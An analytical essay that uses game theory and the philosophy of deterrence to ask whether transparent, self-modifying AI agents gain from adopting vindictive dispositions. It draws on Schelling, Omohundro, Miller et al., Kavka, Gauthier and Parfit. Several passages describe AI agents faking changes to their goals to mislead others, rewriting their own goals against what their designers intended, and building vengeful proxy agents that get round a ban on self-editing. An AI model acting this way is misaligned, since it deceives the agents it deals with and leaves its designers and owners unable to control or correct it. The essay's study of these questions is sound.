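# Whether transparent, self-modifying AI agents gain from adopting vindictive dispositions

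## Costly retaliation, credible threats and what a vindictive disposition is

A vindictive disposition is a standing motive to harm those who have wronged the agent, even when doing so leaves the agent worse off. Several economists have argued since the 1980s that this disposition, which most people regard as a fault, can benefit those who have it, because people who know about it leave them alone. These economists had humans in mind, who mostly cannot choose how angry they get. An AI agent might be able to choose, and it could also let others read its code or hand its decisions to a second program built for the job. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to examine whether such an agent would still gain from being vindictive or could get the same protection with less harm to itself.

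### Why nobody believes a costly threat

Suppose agent B can seize something from agent A, and A can retaliate. The numbers below measure how well each agent does by its original goals, meaning what the agent or its designer wanted before anyone changed the agent's motives.

| What happens | (A, B) |
|---|---|
| B does not attack | (10, 5) |
| B attacks and A lets it pass | (7, 8) |
| B attacks and A retaliates | (4, 1) |

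An attack moves 3 from A to B. Retaliation then costs A another 3 and costs B 7. Call this the deterrence example.

A announces that it will retaliate against any attack. Whether B should believe this depends on what A would do once attacked. A would then get 7 by letting the attack pass and 4 by retaliating, so it would let it pass. B can foresee this, so it attacks and gets 8 instead of the 5 it would get by holding off. The announcement makes no difference because it doesn't change the payoffs. Shavell and Spier (2002) get the same result for extortion in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, where a threat extracts no money if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off and nothing binds the threatener to do it. They assume that the threat can be carried out only once, so the threatener has no reason to take a loss now in order to be believed next time.

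A wants B to believe the threat, because peace is worth 10 to A and an unanswered attack only 7. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), saw that this gives A a reason to bind itself to retaliating, even though it has no reason to retaliate once attacked. In his words, "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". If retaliation were certain, B would get 1 by attacking and 5 by staying away. B would therefore stay away, and A would never have to retaliate and lose 3.

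A commitment is a step that fixes an agent's future conduct, so that the agent can no longer, or will no longer want to, do otherwise. Schelling lists many ways to commit to a threat, such as staking a reputation on it, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the matter to someone whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the resulting losses.

A contract that penalizes A for not retaliating is a weak commitment, because B can pay the third party to cancel it. Suppose A promises to pay C 4 if it ever lets an attack pass. Letting an attack pass would then leave A with 3, while retaliating would leave it with 4. But B can attack and then offer C 1 to cancel the contract. C should accept, since it collects nothing if A retaliates. A then lets the attack pass, and B ends up with 7, which is still more than 5. Schelling makes this point about a house buyer who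 bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet.

Any threat loses its purpose once it has failed, and both sides would then like to undo the commitment if they can. To work, the commitment has to hold even then. Schelling mentions in passing that the threatener might pretend to want revenge enough to outweigh the damage to himself, and adds that this option is probably most open to people who really are vengeful.

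### Anger as a commitment

The economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer developed that aside into a theory of the emotions. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked which tastes people would pick if they could choose, and concluded that they would pick some because those tastes commit them to acts that later look unattractive. Anger is the relevant example here. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises Frank's later book as arguing that a victim who calculates coolly may decide that punishing a cheat isn't worthwhile, but an angry victim will do it anyway.

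In the deterrence example, suppose A gets extra satisfaction *v* from harming someone who has attacked it. After an attack, not retaliating is still worth 7 to A, but retaliating is now worth 4 + *v*. If *v* is greater than 3, A retaliates. B foresees this and doesn't attack, so the outcome is (10, 5) instead of the (7, 8) that would result if A were an ordinary agent.

A gains 3 as measured by its original goals. The satisfaction *v* adds nothing to this gain, because A never has to retaliate. *The Affections and the Passions* (Hirshleifer 1993) insists on a similar standard, that to survive in competition with self-interested players, the emotional party must come out ahead in material payoff, not counting emotional satisfaction. The value of *v* can also be too high. If it exceeds 6, a punished attack is worth more to A than peace (4 + *v* is then more than 10), and A has a reason to provoke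 the attack it was supposed to deter.

All this depends on B knowing A's disposition. If B mistakes a vindictive A for an ordinary one, B attacks, A retaliates, and they end at (4, 1), which leaves A 3 worse off than if it had never been vindictive. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a Doomsday Machine that will answer any attack automatically, but has not yet told anyone when the bomber takes off. B can be deterred without being certain. If B thinks A will retaliate with probability *p*, B's expected payoff from attacking is 8 − 7*p*, which falls below the 5 it gets from not attacking once *p* passes 3/7, or about 43 percent.

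The anger must also be hard to fake. An ordinary A with a convincing scowl gets 10 if B believes the scowl and 7 if B does not, while a truly vindictive A gets 10 or 4. The faker never does worse, so if faking doesn't reduce A's payoff, there is little reason to be truly vindictive. Pinker, following the biologist Robert Trivers, describes the result as an arms race between sham emotions and the ability to detect them. Involuntary signs help others tell real emotions from sham ones, which is why Frank sees an advantage in being known as someone who blushes. Software has its own ways of faking and proving a disposition, which need separate treatment.

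Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, tested whether people respond to anger in this way. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money, here one dollar, and the other either accepts or destroys the whole pot. Before making an offer, the proposer received a written demand from the responder and a short video of the responder's face, angry or neutral. The angry face brought higher offers on average when the demand was for 70 percent, which is hard to believe, but made no difference when it was for 50 percent, which proposers would have believed anyway. This is what we would expect if anger works by making doubtful threats credible. But the responder was a trained actress sending a preset message, so the experiment also shows that performed anger can have this effect, which is somewhat awkward for the theory.

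The review article *Emotions as strategic signals* also raises a theoretical objection, rejecting the game theory underlying Frank's account. Frank wanted emotions to support cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The article argues that this commits him to the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", roughly the idea that a rational agent can stick to a cooperative plan even when it would do better by breaking it. The article regards the criticism of that idea as devastating. The objection may well be right about prisoner's dilemmas, but it does not apply to the deterrence example. If *v* is above 3, retaliation is what a vindictive A most wants to do after an attack, so A does not have to constrain itself.

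### Spite, punishment and revenge

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as an intrinsic motive, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. Vindictiveness is spite triggered by a perceived wrong. Other kinds include a general wish to frustrate everybody and hostility towards a particular group. Hirshleifer similarly distinguishes "affections", which are stable goodwill or ill will towards particular others, from "passions", which respond to what others do. A vindictive disposition is a passion. It is useful for deterrence because others can avoid the harm by behaving well, whereas an agent that would hurt them in any case gives them no reason to hold back.

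Instrumental punishment is harming a wrongdoer because the expected benefits, usually better behaviour in future, outweigh the punisher's losses. To an observer, it can look the same as revenge. A shopkeeper might spend $500 taking a thief to court over a $20 shirt. If she sues to deter other thieves, she is punishing instrumentally, and she would drop the case if nobody could ever learn of it. She is vindictive if she would still sue in the week she retires, with no one watching. Schelling's example of the motor insurer is instrumental. The insurer can threaten to go to court more effectively than the driver it represents because it has a reputation to maintain for future accidents, and nobody involved needs to want revenge.

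The Doomsday Machine is a commitment to retaliate with no motive behind it, so it is not a vindictive disposition. The distinction matters because a tripwire does what its builders specified and then stops, whereas an agent that wants to harm whoever wronged it may look for another way if the first attempt fails, and may treat as wrongs acts that its designers never listed.

If an AI system is trained in a tournament that keeps only the top scorer, hurting rivals helps it win. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that such a system could come to value hurting them as an end in itself. That would be spite rather than vindictiveness, because the rivals have not wronged the system.

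*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports that 60 to 70 percent of responders rejected unfair offers in the standard ultimatum game. When rejecting cost only the responder, and the proposer kept the money regardless, 30 to 40 percent still rejected. The rate was similar when responders also could not let the proposer know they were angry. This is not vindictive behaviour on the definition used here, because the proposer loses nothing, though it probably has the same source. Human anger seems to be poorly targeted. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a review which found that people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. The designer of an AI agent would not have to copy these tendencies.

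Under this definition, the agent itself decides whether it has been wronged. It can be mistaken about the facts, and an agent that retaliates for an attack that never happened is as vindictive as any other. Its standards can also be self-serving, as when an extortionist sincerely feels wronged because the victim refuses to pay.

### Threats that demand something

A deterrent threat is a threat to retaliate if the other side attacks, while a compellent threat is a threat to do harm if the other side refuses a demand. Schelling's example of a compellent threat is a man who comes to the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. Schelling observes that the man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

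The division example shows how a vindictive disposition works with demands. A and B are dividing something worth 10, and each can either yield or insist on the larger share.

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | (5, 5) | (2, 8) |
| **A insists** | (8, 2) | (−5, −5) |

Game theorists call this game Chicken, or hawk-dove. A player does better to insist if the other yields (8 rather than 5) and to yield if the other insists (2 rather than −5). B should therefore yield whenever it puts the chance that A will insist above 30 percent, the point at which both choices have an expected value of 4.1 for B.

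Suppose A regards any refusal by B as a wrong and values harming B in return at more than 7. A then prefers fighting to backing down, because −5 plus more than 7 is better than 2. If B can see this, B yields and A collects 8. This is the same disposition that protected A in the deterrence example, but with a stronger motive and a broader idea of what counts as a wrong. Here A uses it to take 3 from B, which would have accepted equal shares.

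B can also acquire the disposition. If both do so before either has seen the other's, they end at (−5, −5). Schelling illustrates this with a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter in a society where the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. If each signs a final offer before the other's letter arrives, there may be no sale.

### What changes with software

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves. Most of the methods they try are ambiguous or only sometimes available. In a society where saying "cross my heart" was absolutely binding, he wrote, bargaining would reduce to game strategy and the mechanics of communication. Software agents could come much closer than people do to making such binding promises.

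A transparent agent is one whose code, goals or decision rule others can inspect, fully or in part. Inspection replaces the angry face as B's evidence for estimating *p*, and it might be more reliable.

An AI agent's goals can also be edited. A programmer might set A's *v* to 4, enough to deter B but too little to make A welcome a fight, which no person can do with their own temper. An agent with access to its own goals might do the same, a possibility the AI researcher Steve Omohundro raised in 2008 when he discussed adding revenge to a system's goals. But after an attack, anyone who still holds A's original goals and can still edit the agent would gain 3 by deleting *v*, so B will want to know who has that access.

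Finally, A could keep its own goals unchanged and have a delegate built with the goals it needs. Schelling says a bargaining agent can help its principal by carrying instructions that are difficult to change or by having incentives of its own. A human delegate with exactly the right incentives is hard to find and may take a bribe from B. A program could have the required *v* and no use for money, so a payment from B would not sway it.

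An AI could become vindictive without anyone choosing that outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that training could favour spiteful goals because they make other agents more compliant. It also doubts that other agents would respond much to how spiteful a given AI is, since they may lack information about what shaped its preferences or may have already made their own commitments. The AI would then be motivated to retaliate without deterring others, and in the deterrence example it would get 4 where an ordinary agent gets 7.

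## Rewriting one's own goals to include revenge

An agent that can edit its own goals usually has good reason to leave them alone, because it judges any proposed change by the goals it has now. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books and could acquire the goal of burning them. The change would make it work against its current goals for the rest of its existence, so it should refuse. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) concluded that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification.

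Omohundro made an exception for revenge, although it looks like another change that an agent should refuse. After an attack, a vindictive A gets 4 by its original goals, compared with 7 for an ordinary A.

### Why agents usually keep their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the argument for keeping one's goals into a theorem. The agent's goals are represented by a utility function, which scores outcomes numerically. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the utility function it will use at the next step.

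How the agent uses this power depends on how it evaluates the future. If it scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, it will switch to one that gives every outcome the top score, as a chess program might if it found a bug that let it rewrite its goals. An agent that overlooks how edits affect its later behaviour is indifferent between them, and may ruin itself by accident. The theorem covers an agent that foresees how it will act after an edit and scores the results by its current utility function. Such an agent may still edit itself, but it will keep acting as well as possible by its original goals. Hibbard (2011) had reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement.

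The proof by Everitt and colleagues assumes that what the agent later observes does not depend on its edits. They regard this as mainly a technical assumption, but in the deterrence example it determines whether A can gain from adding a desire for revenge. If B cannot respond to A's goals, B attacks with some fixed probability *q*. An ordinary A then expects 10 − 3*q* and a vindictive A expects 10 − 6*q*, so A can only lose by making the edit. If B can read A's goals, the assumption fails, and the edit can benefit A by keeping B from attacking.

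### Omohundro's exception

In the talk, Omohundro gave three circumstances in which an agent would want to change its goals, all of which arise because a utility function has to exist physically. An agent might have a peculiar goal about the contents of its own utility function, or it might save memory by deleting parts it never expects to use. He thought these two cases unlikely to matter much. He found the third more interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict can add a term to its utility function that "encourages revenge even if it is costly", as Omohundro wrote in the paper, and then reveal its new goals to the opponent. If the opponent believes what it sees, it may decide not to attack.

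*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a broader version. An agent might miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side. It could then adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal, meaning one it values for its own sake, and let others verify this. The same change would work for threats. An agent that had announced it would retaliate would do so to keep its word, without wanting to hurt anyone, so it would not be vindictive in the sense used here. The case for changing one's goals is therefore wider than the case for revenge, because an agent gains if others expect it to retaliate, whatever its motive.

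### When the change pays

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) built a general argument on Omohundro's exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. The strong orthogonality thesis is that, in any environment, almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. Miller et al. think it fails where intelligent agents see an advantage in changing their goals.

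They start from the premise that an agent should rewrite its goals if, and only if, it expects this to serve the goals it already has. They expect this to happen mostly when the agent cares how others treat it and others can observe its goals at least partly. An AI powerful enough to ignore everybody else would gain nothing by impressing them, and others cannot respond to a change they know nothing about. A reviewer, whose report the journal published, objected that these two conditions are not enough to make a change worthwhile, because the agent's goals must also differ from what the others would like them to be. In the deterrence example, if B had no wish to attack, A would have no use for revenge, even if it cared a great deal about B's behaviour and was perfectly transparent.

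In the example so far, every attacker responds to what it sees. But some attackers may be unable to read A's code, or may have committed themselves to attacking before they met A. Let *u* be the share of attackers who will attack regardless of A's goals. The others would attack an ordinary A but leave a vindictive one alone.

An ordinary A gets 7 every time, since everyone attacks and it never retaliates. A vindictive A gets 10 from the attackers it deters and 4 from those it does not:

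10(1 − *u*) + 4*u* = 10 − 6*u*

A averages more than 7, its payoff without the change, only when *u*, the share of attackers who ignore threats, is below one half. A averages 8.8 when *u* is one fifth, so it gains from the change, but 6.4 when *u* is three fifths, so it would have done better to stay as it was.

The threshold is one half because A saves 3 by deterring an attack and loses 3 by retaliating. More generally, if A saves *g* by deterring an attack and loses *c* by retaliating, it gains from the change when *u* is below *g*/(*g* + *c*). If A lost 9 by retaliating instead of 3, more than three quarters of its attackers would have to be deterrable for the change to benefit it. So an agent that can retaliate only by badly damaging itself has to be much more confident that its attackers can be deterred.

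### Acting vengefully without changing goals

One of the paper's reviewers found its central condition close to contradictory, because if vengeful behaviour best serves A's original goals, then A, being good at pursuing those goals, should behave that way without needing new ones.

Miller and colleagues replied that the best available course of action can include changing one's goals. In their example, a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions will shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it adopts a different utility function. Good behaviour under the old goals will not satisfy him. The reviewer accepted the example but doubted that anything general followed from it.

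The reply holds up in the deterrence example, but it proves less than the paper's argument requires. An A that keeps its goals and merely intends to take revenge is no more believable than one that merely announces it, so something about A has to change before B decides, though not necessarily its goals. If B can read all of A's code, A could install a fixed rule to retaliate when attacked, and this would deter B just as well. Changing A's goals has an advantage mainly when B can tell what A wants but cannot follow in detail how A makes decisions.

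Another reviewer raised updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows whatever policy would have been best to adopt at the outset, even if following it now leaves the agent worse off. Such an agent could sometimes retaliate without modifying itself. The reviewer thought this might undermine the whole argument, because agents would rather adopt this theory than give up their goals. The authors set the question aside. B would still need evidence that A decides in this way.

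The same reviewer asked why an AI would not mislead people about its goals. Miller and colleagues agree that an agent would do better to fake the change than to make it if nobody noticed. In the fictional story that opens their paper, the AI considers faking the change but decides it would probably get caught.

A genuine change is better than a fake one only if attackers detect fakes often enough. Suppose they always recognise a genuine change and see through a fake with probability *d*. A faker never takes the loss from retaliating. It gets 7 from the share *u* who attack regardless and an average of 10 − 3*d* from the rest, because it gets 7 if they see through the fake and 10 if they don't. The genuine change is better only when *d* is greater than *u*/(1 − *u*). If a fifth of attackers can't be deterred, *d* has to be above 25 percent, and if two fifths can't, it has to be above 67 percent.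 Faking becomes more attractive as more attackers ignore threats, because a sincere A has to retaliate against all of them.

### Reputation loses some of its value

People often carry out threats at a loss to themselves to protect a reputation, and an AI that meets many opponents might do the same without any taste for revenge. Retaliating once would reduce A's payoff by 3, but it could prevent a loss of 3 at every later meeting. Miller and colleagues accept that reputation can reduce the need to rewrite one's goals, but add that the ability to rewrite them makes reputation less effective.

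Suppose A does not retaliate against one attack. If it cannot edit itself, later opponents will see it as an easy target, and A may go on losing 3 at each meeting. If it can, it could add revenge to its goals the next day, show everyone the change and be safe again, so the lapse does it very little harm. The next opponent can foresee this and will conclude that A has no strong reason to protect its reputation. A must then actually change its goals to deter attacks, because opponents no longer treat its record as evidence that it will retaliate.

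Declining to change also becomes informative. Miller and colleagues compare it to a spell that would visibly compel a person to tell the truth. If anyone could cast it before a first date or a criminal trial, people would distrust those who did not. Similarly, suppose B cannot see anyone's goals and believes that half of all agents are vindictive. Attacking has an expected payoff of 4.5 for B, less than the 5 it gets by holding off, so B leaves everybody alone and ordinary agents get 10. If agents can reveal their goals, the vindictive ones do so, B infers that the rest are harmless, and the ordinary agents' payoff falls to 7. They have not changed, but they are no longer protected by B's uncertainty about who is vindictive. This loss would create some of the pressure to become vindictive, and an agent could face that pressure even if it would have preferred a world in which nobody could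 edit or display their goals.

### Drifting away from the original goals

Once A is vindictive, it has no wish to delete its vindictiveness, even when it becomes inconvenient, because it now prefers retaliating to letting an attack pass. A vindictive agent keeps revenge as a goal for the same reason that other agents normally don't adopt it. B might still worry because A's goals are so easy to edit, but the danger comes from people who still hold the original goals, or from a hidden mechanism that restores them.

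If A changes its goals, its original goals are at risk because later changes will have to satisfy only the new ones. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To secure an alliance, both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally, each expecting to get more of what it originally wanted. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because under their mixed goals the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The first AI ends up trying to rid the universe of paperclips after two voluntary changes, each an improvement by the goals it had at the time.

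The same could happen to a vindictive A. Because it counts harm to past attackers as a gain, it might accept a further change that helped it hunt them down, even if its original goals would never have justified the losses. The remedy proposed in the paper is for A to add, at the same time as the desire for revenge, a strong aversion to any later change that would leave it worse off by its original goals.

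This safeguard has to work as a veto. If it required A to make every change that benefited its original goals, A would have to delete its vindictiveness immediately after an attack, because the deletion would then gain 3, and B would no longer fear it. A veto allows the deletion without requiring it, and the new A does not want it. But Miller and colleagues note that others will trust a change less if the agent's earlier goals have made it easier to undo. B will therefore want to examine A's safeguards more closely when they protect A's original goals more carefully.

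The paper also considers what happens if competition is so severe that an agent slightly less successful than its neighbours dies. Each agent then has to devote more and more of its goals to influencing others, and the survivors might all end up with nearly the same utility function. A reviewer saw little reason to expect this, since agents might instead become more varied or go on changing forever. The authors gave more weight to that possibility in revision, and their example of aggressive and passive agents supports it. Aggression works against passive agents but is disastrous against other aggressive ones, so both kinds can coexist.

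The reviewer also objected that if all agents came to want the same things, they should be able to cooperate and stop the competition that had made their goals converge. But converging on vindictiveness would not bring peace, because cooperation depends on what the shared goals are about. Two agents that both want paperclips have a common aim, but if each wants revenge on whoever has wronged it, they may be enemies even though they have the same line of code.

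### Handing revenge to a delegate

An agent can also keep its own goals and build another agent to retaliate. Economists have studied this as strategic delegation, mostly in firms. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) examined how owners write pay contracts for managers who compete on their behalf. They found that owners gain by rewarding something other than profit. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner pays the manager more for extra output than the output adds to profit, which makes the manager more aggressive. When firms with differentiated products compete on price, owners do the opposite, which makes managers less aggressive. The best delegate may therefore be more or less aggressive than its principal, depending on how the rival responds.

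*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that when players act through delegates whose contracts everyone knows, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without making someone else worse off. In the deterrence example, peace at (10, 5) and an unanswered attack at (7, 8) are both Pareto optimal, so the result does not single out the peace that A prefers. Delegation can help A because A is the one using it, but B may have a delegate too.

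*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example close to revenge, using an ultimatum game with only two possible offers. The low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and the high offer reverses these amounts. A responder acting for herself accepts $1, so she receives the low offer. If she instead hires a "tough" delegate whom she pays only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, the proposer has to make the high offer, and the responder gets $5 minus the delegate's fee. The delegate rejects low offers because the contract pays for it, not out of anger.

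Koçkesen and Ok cite a result by the economist Michael Katz that delegation through unobservable contracts leaves the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game unchanged. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.) But they argue that a proposer who cannot read the contract may still learn something from seeing that there is a delegate. Nobody would pay for a delegate who accepts low offers, since they could accept those offers themselves for free. The same inference could help an AI agent whose code is hard to read. If A has visibly spent resources on a separate system with the power to retaliate, B has some reason to think that the system will use it.

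If building and running the delegate reduces A's payoff by *f*, A gets 10 − 6*u* − *f*, so delegation beats doing nothing only when *u*, the share of attackers who can't be deterred, is below (3 − *f*)/6. When *f* is 0.6, this limit falls from one half to two fifths.

Delegation is also harder to make irreversible. A rewritten A retaliates because it wants to, but an A that has delegated keeps its original goals and would gain 3 by recalling the delegate after an attack, so it has to make recall impossible. Koçkesen and Ok assume that nobody can renegotiate the contract once the game has begun. Earlier renegotiation seems to do less harm. In a model of two competing firms, *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* shows that contracts keep their strategic value if owners can revise them before they become common knowledge, although many more outcomes become possible,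 including the one that maximises the firms' joint profit. A can therefore adjust its delegate freely until B has read the final version. If A can still switch the delegate off after that, B can attack and expect A to switch it off.

A loses control in different ways by rewriting its own goals and by delegating revenge. Rewriting affects everything A does, because A will now weigh revenge even in decisions about its ordinary business. With delegation, A still runs its own affairs by its original goals and gives the delegate only the means to retaliate. But if the delegate mistakes an accident for an attack, A may know about the mistake and be unable to stop the retaliation. If A rewrites its own goals instead, it can use everything it knows to decide whether anyone has wronged it.

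Measured by the original goals, retaliation loses 3 whether A delegates it or rewrites its own goals to include it. If A delegates, A feels the loss and the delegate has nothing at stake. If A rewrites its goals, it no longer regrets the loss, which falls on the designer or owner who still holds the original goals and now has an agent that disagrees about whether the fight was worth it. The designer might forbid A to edit its goals, but that would not rule out revenge. Omohundro pointed out that a system averse to changing itself could build proxy agents to do what it will not, and a vengeful delegate would be such a proxy.

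## Whether it is rational to retaliate once deterrence has failed

Suppose A has good reason to become disposed to retaliate and does, but B attacks anyway. In the deterrence example, A can now get 7 by letting the attack pass or 4 by retaliating. If this is a one-off encounter, retaliating can't deter future attacks. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether a rational agent would still retaliate.

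Their answers affect whether A needs a vindictive disposition. If retaliating is rational because the plan to retaliate was rational, A can simply decide to retaliate if attacked, and if B knows that A is rational, B will expect A to follow through. If retaliating is irrational, a rational A cannot sincerely intend to do it and would first have to become a different kind of agent.

If an agent has already added revenge to its goals, retaliating after deterrence fails is rational by its own standards, because it now prefers to retaliate. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, considers someone who implants such a desire in himself. He grants that acting on it is rational, but only in a minimal sense, because the new desire does not fit with the person's other desires. The case is harder when an agent has kept its original goals and merely intends to retaliate.

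### Judging the intention and the act separately

Kavka (2022), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (the first chapter dates from 1978), sets out the problem as three statements that look plausible but cannot all be true:

1. Retaliating after an attack would be irrational, because it does harm without a compensating benefit.
2. Intending to retaliate is rational, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
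3. If it would be irrational to do something, it is irrational to intend to do it.

Kavka gives up the third claim. An intention can have effects even if no one ever acts on it, and A's intention to retaliate deters B. If a fifth of attackers ignore threats, A averages 8.8 with the intention and 7 without it, so it does well to form it. Once attacked, A would still do better not to retaliate, which gives it 7 rather than 4. Lewis agrees that forming the intention and later retaliating are different actions, so one can approve of the first and condemn the second without contradiction.

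Kavka mainly considers the moral version of the problem. A nation might be able to prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody. He argues that it can be right to form this intention and wrong to act on it, if the intention is very likely to prevent the attack and the stakes are high enough.

Kavka's "toxin puzzle" makes the same point without any threats. Someone who can reliably read your intentions offers to pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day. By the afternoon you already have the money, so drinking would gain you nothing. Kavka concludes that you had excellent reason to form the intention but have no reason to carry it out.

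But if you know in advance that you will have no reason to drink, and that you are rational, you can't sincerely intend to drink. A is in the same position when it tries to intend retaliation. Kavka accepts this and concludes that a rational agent may have good reason to make itself less rational, or a good person to make himself worse. Such a person would need an indirect method, perhaps a programme of re-education that he expects to change his values. Kavka compares this with handing control of the retaliation to a vengeful person or an automatic machine, and treats the altered future self as a third kind of agent that could carry it out. An AI that can edit its goals could create that future self directly.

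Kavka also discusses a nation that keeps its weapons but puts off deciding whether to use them. If retaliation would be terrible enough, even a small chance of it may deter. If retaliation lowered B's payoff by 300 instead of 7, any chance above 1 percent would deter B, compared with 43 percent in the deterrence example. But this depends on B's uncertainty, so A gains nothing by leaving the decision open if B can read A's code well enough to work out what A would eventually decide.

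### Letting the plan decide the act

In 1984, Gauthier kept the third statement and gave up the first. He argued that if retaliation were irrational, rational agents could not form the intentions they need, and that a rational agent should assess whole plans instead of isolated acts. In the deterrence example, the plan to retaliate has an average payoff of 8.8, so on his view A should carry it out even when this means getting 4 instead of 7.

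Kavka replies that a trait may benefit the person who has it without being rational. If a billionaire gave fortunes to everyone who had some plainly irrational trait, it would be sensible to try to acquire the trait, but the trait would still be irrational. He also points out that rational people change their plans when they learn something important. After an attack, A has learned that the peace it was planning for is no longer available.

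Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, presses the objection with a story about two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One has a bomb and tries to enslave the other with threats. The other protects himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. The first person then carelessly threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit asks whether the second person, if he is rational, must refuse and die.

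Parfit tests three versions of Gauthier's principle on this story, and they also give different answers for A:

- It is rational to act on a disposition if one had good reason to acquire it. The islander should then die for the coconut, and A should always retaliate.
- It is rational to act on it if one still has reason to think that acquiring it made one's life go better overall. If the disposition once saved the islander's life, he should still die for the coconut. A should retaliate if its past gains from deterrence exceed its present loss.
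- It is rational to act on it if having it is making one's life go better now. The islander can hand over the coconut, and A should let a one-off attack pass.

The third version is the most believable, but it no longer supports retaliation. It also undermines Gauthier's case for keeping promises, since someone who has already benefited from making a promise may do better by losing his trustworthiness just long enough to break it.

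Parfit himself thinks one can have good reason to make oneself act irrationally. He imagines a robber who will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While the drug lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts is an unwelcome side-effect. A's retaliation would likewise be a side-effect of a disposition that A had good reason to acquire.

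In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his earlier defence of deterrence, though he still held that a plan can justify an act. He thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". His revised rule is that an agent should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made the commitment. Someone who drinks the toxin is better off, because they are ill but have a million dollars. A farmer who promises help in return for help with his harvest is also better off keeping his promise than if he had harvested alone. But if A's threat fails, A gets 4 by retaliating and would have got 7 if it had never threatened, so it should not retaliate. Because A knows this in advance, it cannot sincerely make the threat.

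Gauthier allows an exception for general policies. Suppose A meets ten would-be attackers and its policy of retaliating deters eight of them. A gets 88 with the policy and 70 without it, even counting the two attackers it fails to deter. Each act of retaliation is then part of a policy that has left A better off.

The exception does not cover what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would be disastrous for the threatener to carry out. Suppose A loses 100 by retaliating instead of 3, one attacker in a hundred ignores threats, and A expects to meet twenty attackers. The policy would gain A about 39 on average. But if a threat fails, A loses 100 by carrying it out and gains at most 57 by deterring the other nineteen attackers. On Gauthier's account, A would refuse to carry out the threat, so it cannot sincerely adopt the policy.

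Kavka, Lewis and Parfit seem to be right about one-off retaliation, and Gauthier eventually came to largely agree with them. That strengthens the case for changing A's goals, because if A reasons well about each act, it cannot get the protection of deterrence just by deciding in advance to retaliate.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Some AI theorists have proposed a different way for an agent to reason. They were interested in situations where others can predict what an agent will do, which includes any situation where others can read its code.

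An ordinary agent uses everything it has learned to pick the best act still open to it. An agent using updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, instead follows the policy that would have looked best from some starting point, before it learned what situation it was in. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation that might arise. If A starts out believing that a fifth of attackers ignore threats, never retaliating is worth 7 and always retaliating is worth 8.8, so A retaliates when attacked.

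Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, often leads to the same act for a different reason. The agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that others may also be running. When B reads A's code to predict its behavior, B is in effect running A's procedure, so A's answer must be the same in B's prediction as after a real attack. B therefore attacks if it predicts that A will let the attack pass, and stays away if it predicts retaliation.

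Both approaches remove the need for a vengeful motive. A gets no satisfaction from hurting B, so it has no reason to provoke an attack or to accept later changes that would help it hunt down old enemies. It can also be more selective than a vindictive agent. Suppose A can tell, after an attack, whether any threat could have influenced the attacker. If A spared the attackers that no threat could have influenced and threatened the rest, it would earn an average of 10 − 3*u*, or 9.4 when *u* is one fifth. A vindictive A would punish every attacker and average 8.8.

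But B could exploit that leniency by making itself unable to respond to threats and then attacking. A would have to spare only attackers that had not deliberately made themselves unresponsive, and it may be hard to establish which attackers those are.

Others must still verify the policy, since an ordinary agent can claim to be updateless as easily as it can claim to be angry.

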